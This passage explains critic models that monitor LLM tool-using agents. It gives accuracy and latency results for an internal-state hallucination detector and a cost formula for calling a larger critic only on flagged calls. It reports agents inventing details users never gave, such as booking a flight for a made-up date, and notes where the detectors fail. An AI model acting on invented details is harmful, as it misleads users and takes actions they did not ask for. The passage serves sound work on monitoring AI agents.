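The critic that Lin and colleagues trained in ICRL matched larger critics while writing shorter comments. It therefore generates fewer tokens, and each takes roughly a quarter of the computation that a 32-billion-parameter critic needs per token. The developer also has only one model to host.

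In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) go further and let the critic read the solver's internal states. They study agents that call software tools and tend to invent details the user never gave. A user might ask for a flight to Sydney and the agent might book one for a date it made up.

One critic consists of the frozen solver with a small set of added weights. While the solver writes a tool call, the critic processes the same tokens, but its output is ignored until the call is complete. A special token then prompts the critic to write a verdict of a few tokens, such as "ungrounded: date".

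The table compares it with a separate 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the same examples. Accuracy is the probability that the critic ranks a call with an invented detail as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Internal-state critic | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay per tool call | 58 ms | 884 ms |
| Qwen solver, tasks similar to training | 0.966 | 0.915 |
| Qwen solver, tasks from another collection | 0.925 | 0.884 |
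| Llama solver, tasks similar to training | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Llama solver, tasks from another collection | 0.649 | 0.630 |

The internal-state critic is about fifteen times faster than the judge and at least as accurate. On faster serving software, its delay fell below 10 milliseconds. Training the critic took three to five GPU-hours, and the judge needed similar training, so choosing the critic adds almost no training compute. However, the critic saves less computation than time. Its added weights change the model's internal states, so it needs its own pass over the text, even if that pass runs in parallel with the solver's.

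With the Llama solver, both critics did badly on the second collection of tasks. The internal-state critic works only if the solver's internal states contain a signal that something is missing, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that most of this critic's errors came from breakdowns in the solver. It is therefore a poor substitute for an independent critic when the solver breaks down.

It did help the Qwen agent in use. On tasks similar to those in training, the share of executed details that were correct rose from 49.7% to 69.8%, and the share of tasks completed from 16.4% to 22.1%. A message that blocked the call without naming the invented detail also made the agent safer, but it then supplied fewer of the details its tasks required.

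### Calling the critic only when in doubt

Many answers are fine and don't need an expensive critic. If a cheap detector costs d per query and flags a share φ of the answers, the cost per query is

c = c_solver + d + φ × c_critic

where c_critic includes any revision that follows. The share flagged depends on how many answers are faulty (p), how many of those the detector catches (t), and how often it flags a sound answer by mistake (f):

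φ = p t + (1 − p) f

The internal-state critic could be such a detector. On the Qwen tasks similar to training, 35% of tool calls contained an invented detail. The detector caught 97.2% of these calls and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so a larger critic would have to read a fraction φ = 0.35 × 0.972 + 0.65 × 0.10 ≈ 0.41 of all calls. On the other collection, 20.7% of calls contained an invented detail and the detector caught 80.6% of them. With the same false-alarm rate, the larger critic would read about 25% of calls.

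Vijayvargiya and Lokesh didn't test this combination, and the calculation sets the detector's threshold using the test results, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. On the second collection, the detector would miss about one invented detail in five, and those details would never reach the larger critic.

Critic-R's training data suggest that a smaller model could save much of the computation by judging each search first and passing only the doubtful ones to the 72-billion-parameter critic. Alam and colleagues used the large critic for both jobs. It judged all 78,000 searches in the data, but only about 11,000, or 14%, needed rewriting. The share among all searches run is higher, because they kept only those from correctly answered questions.
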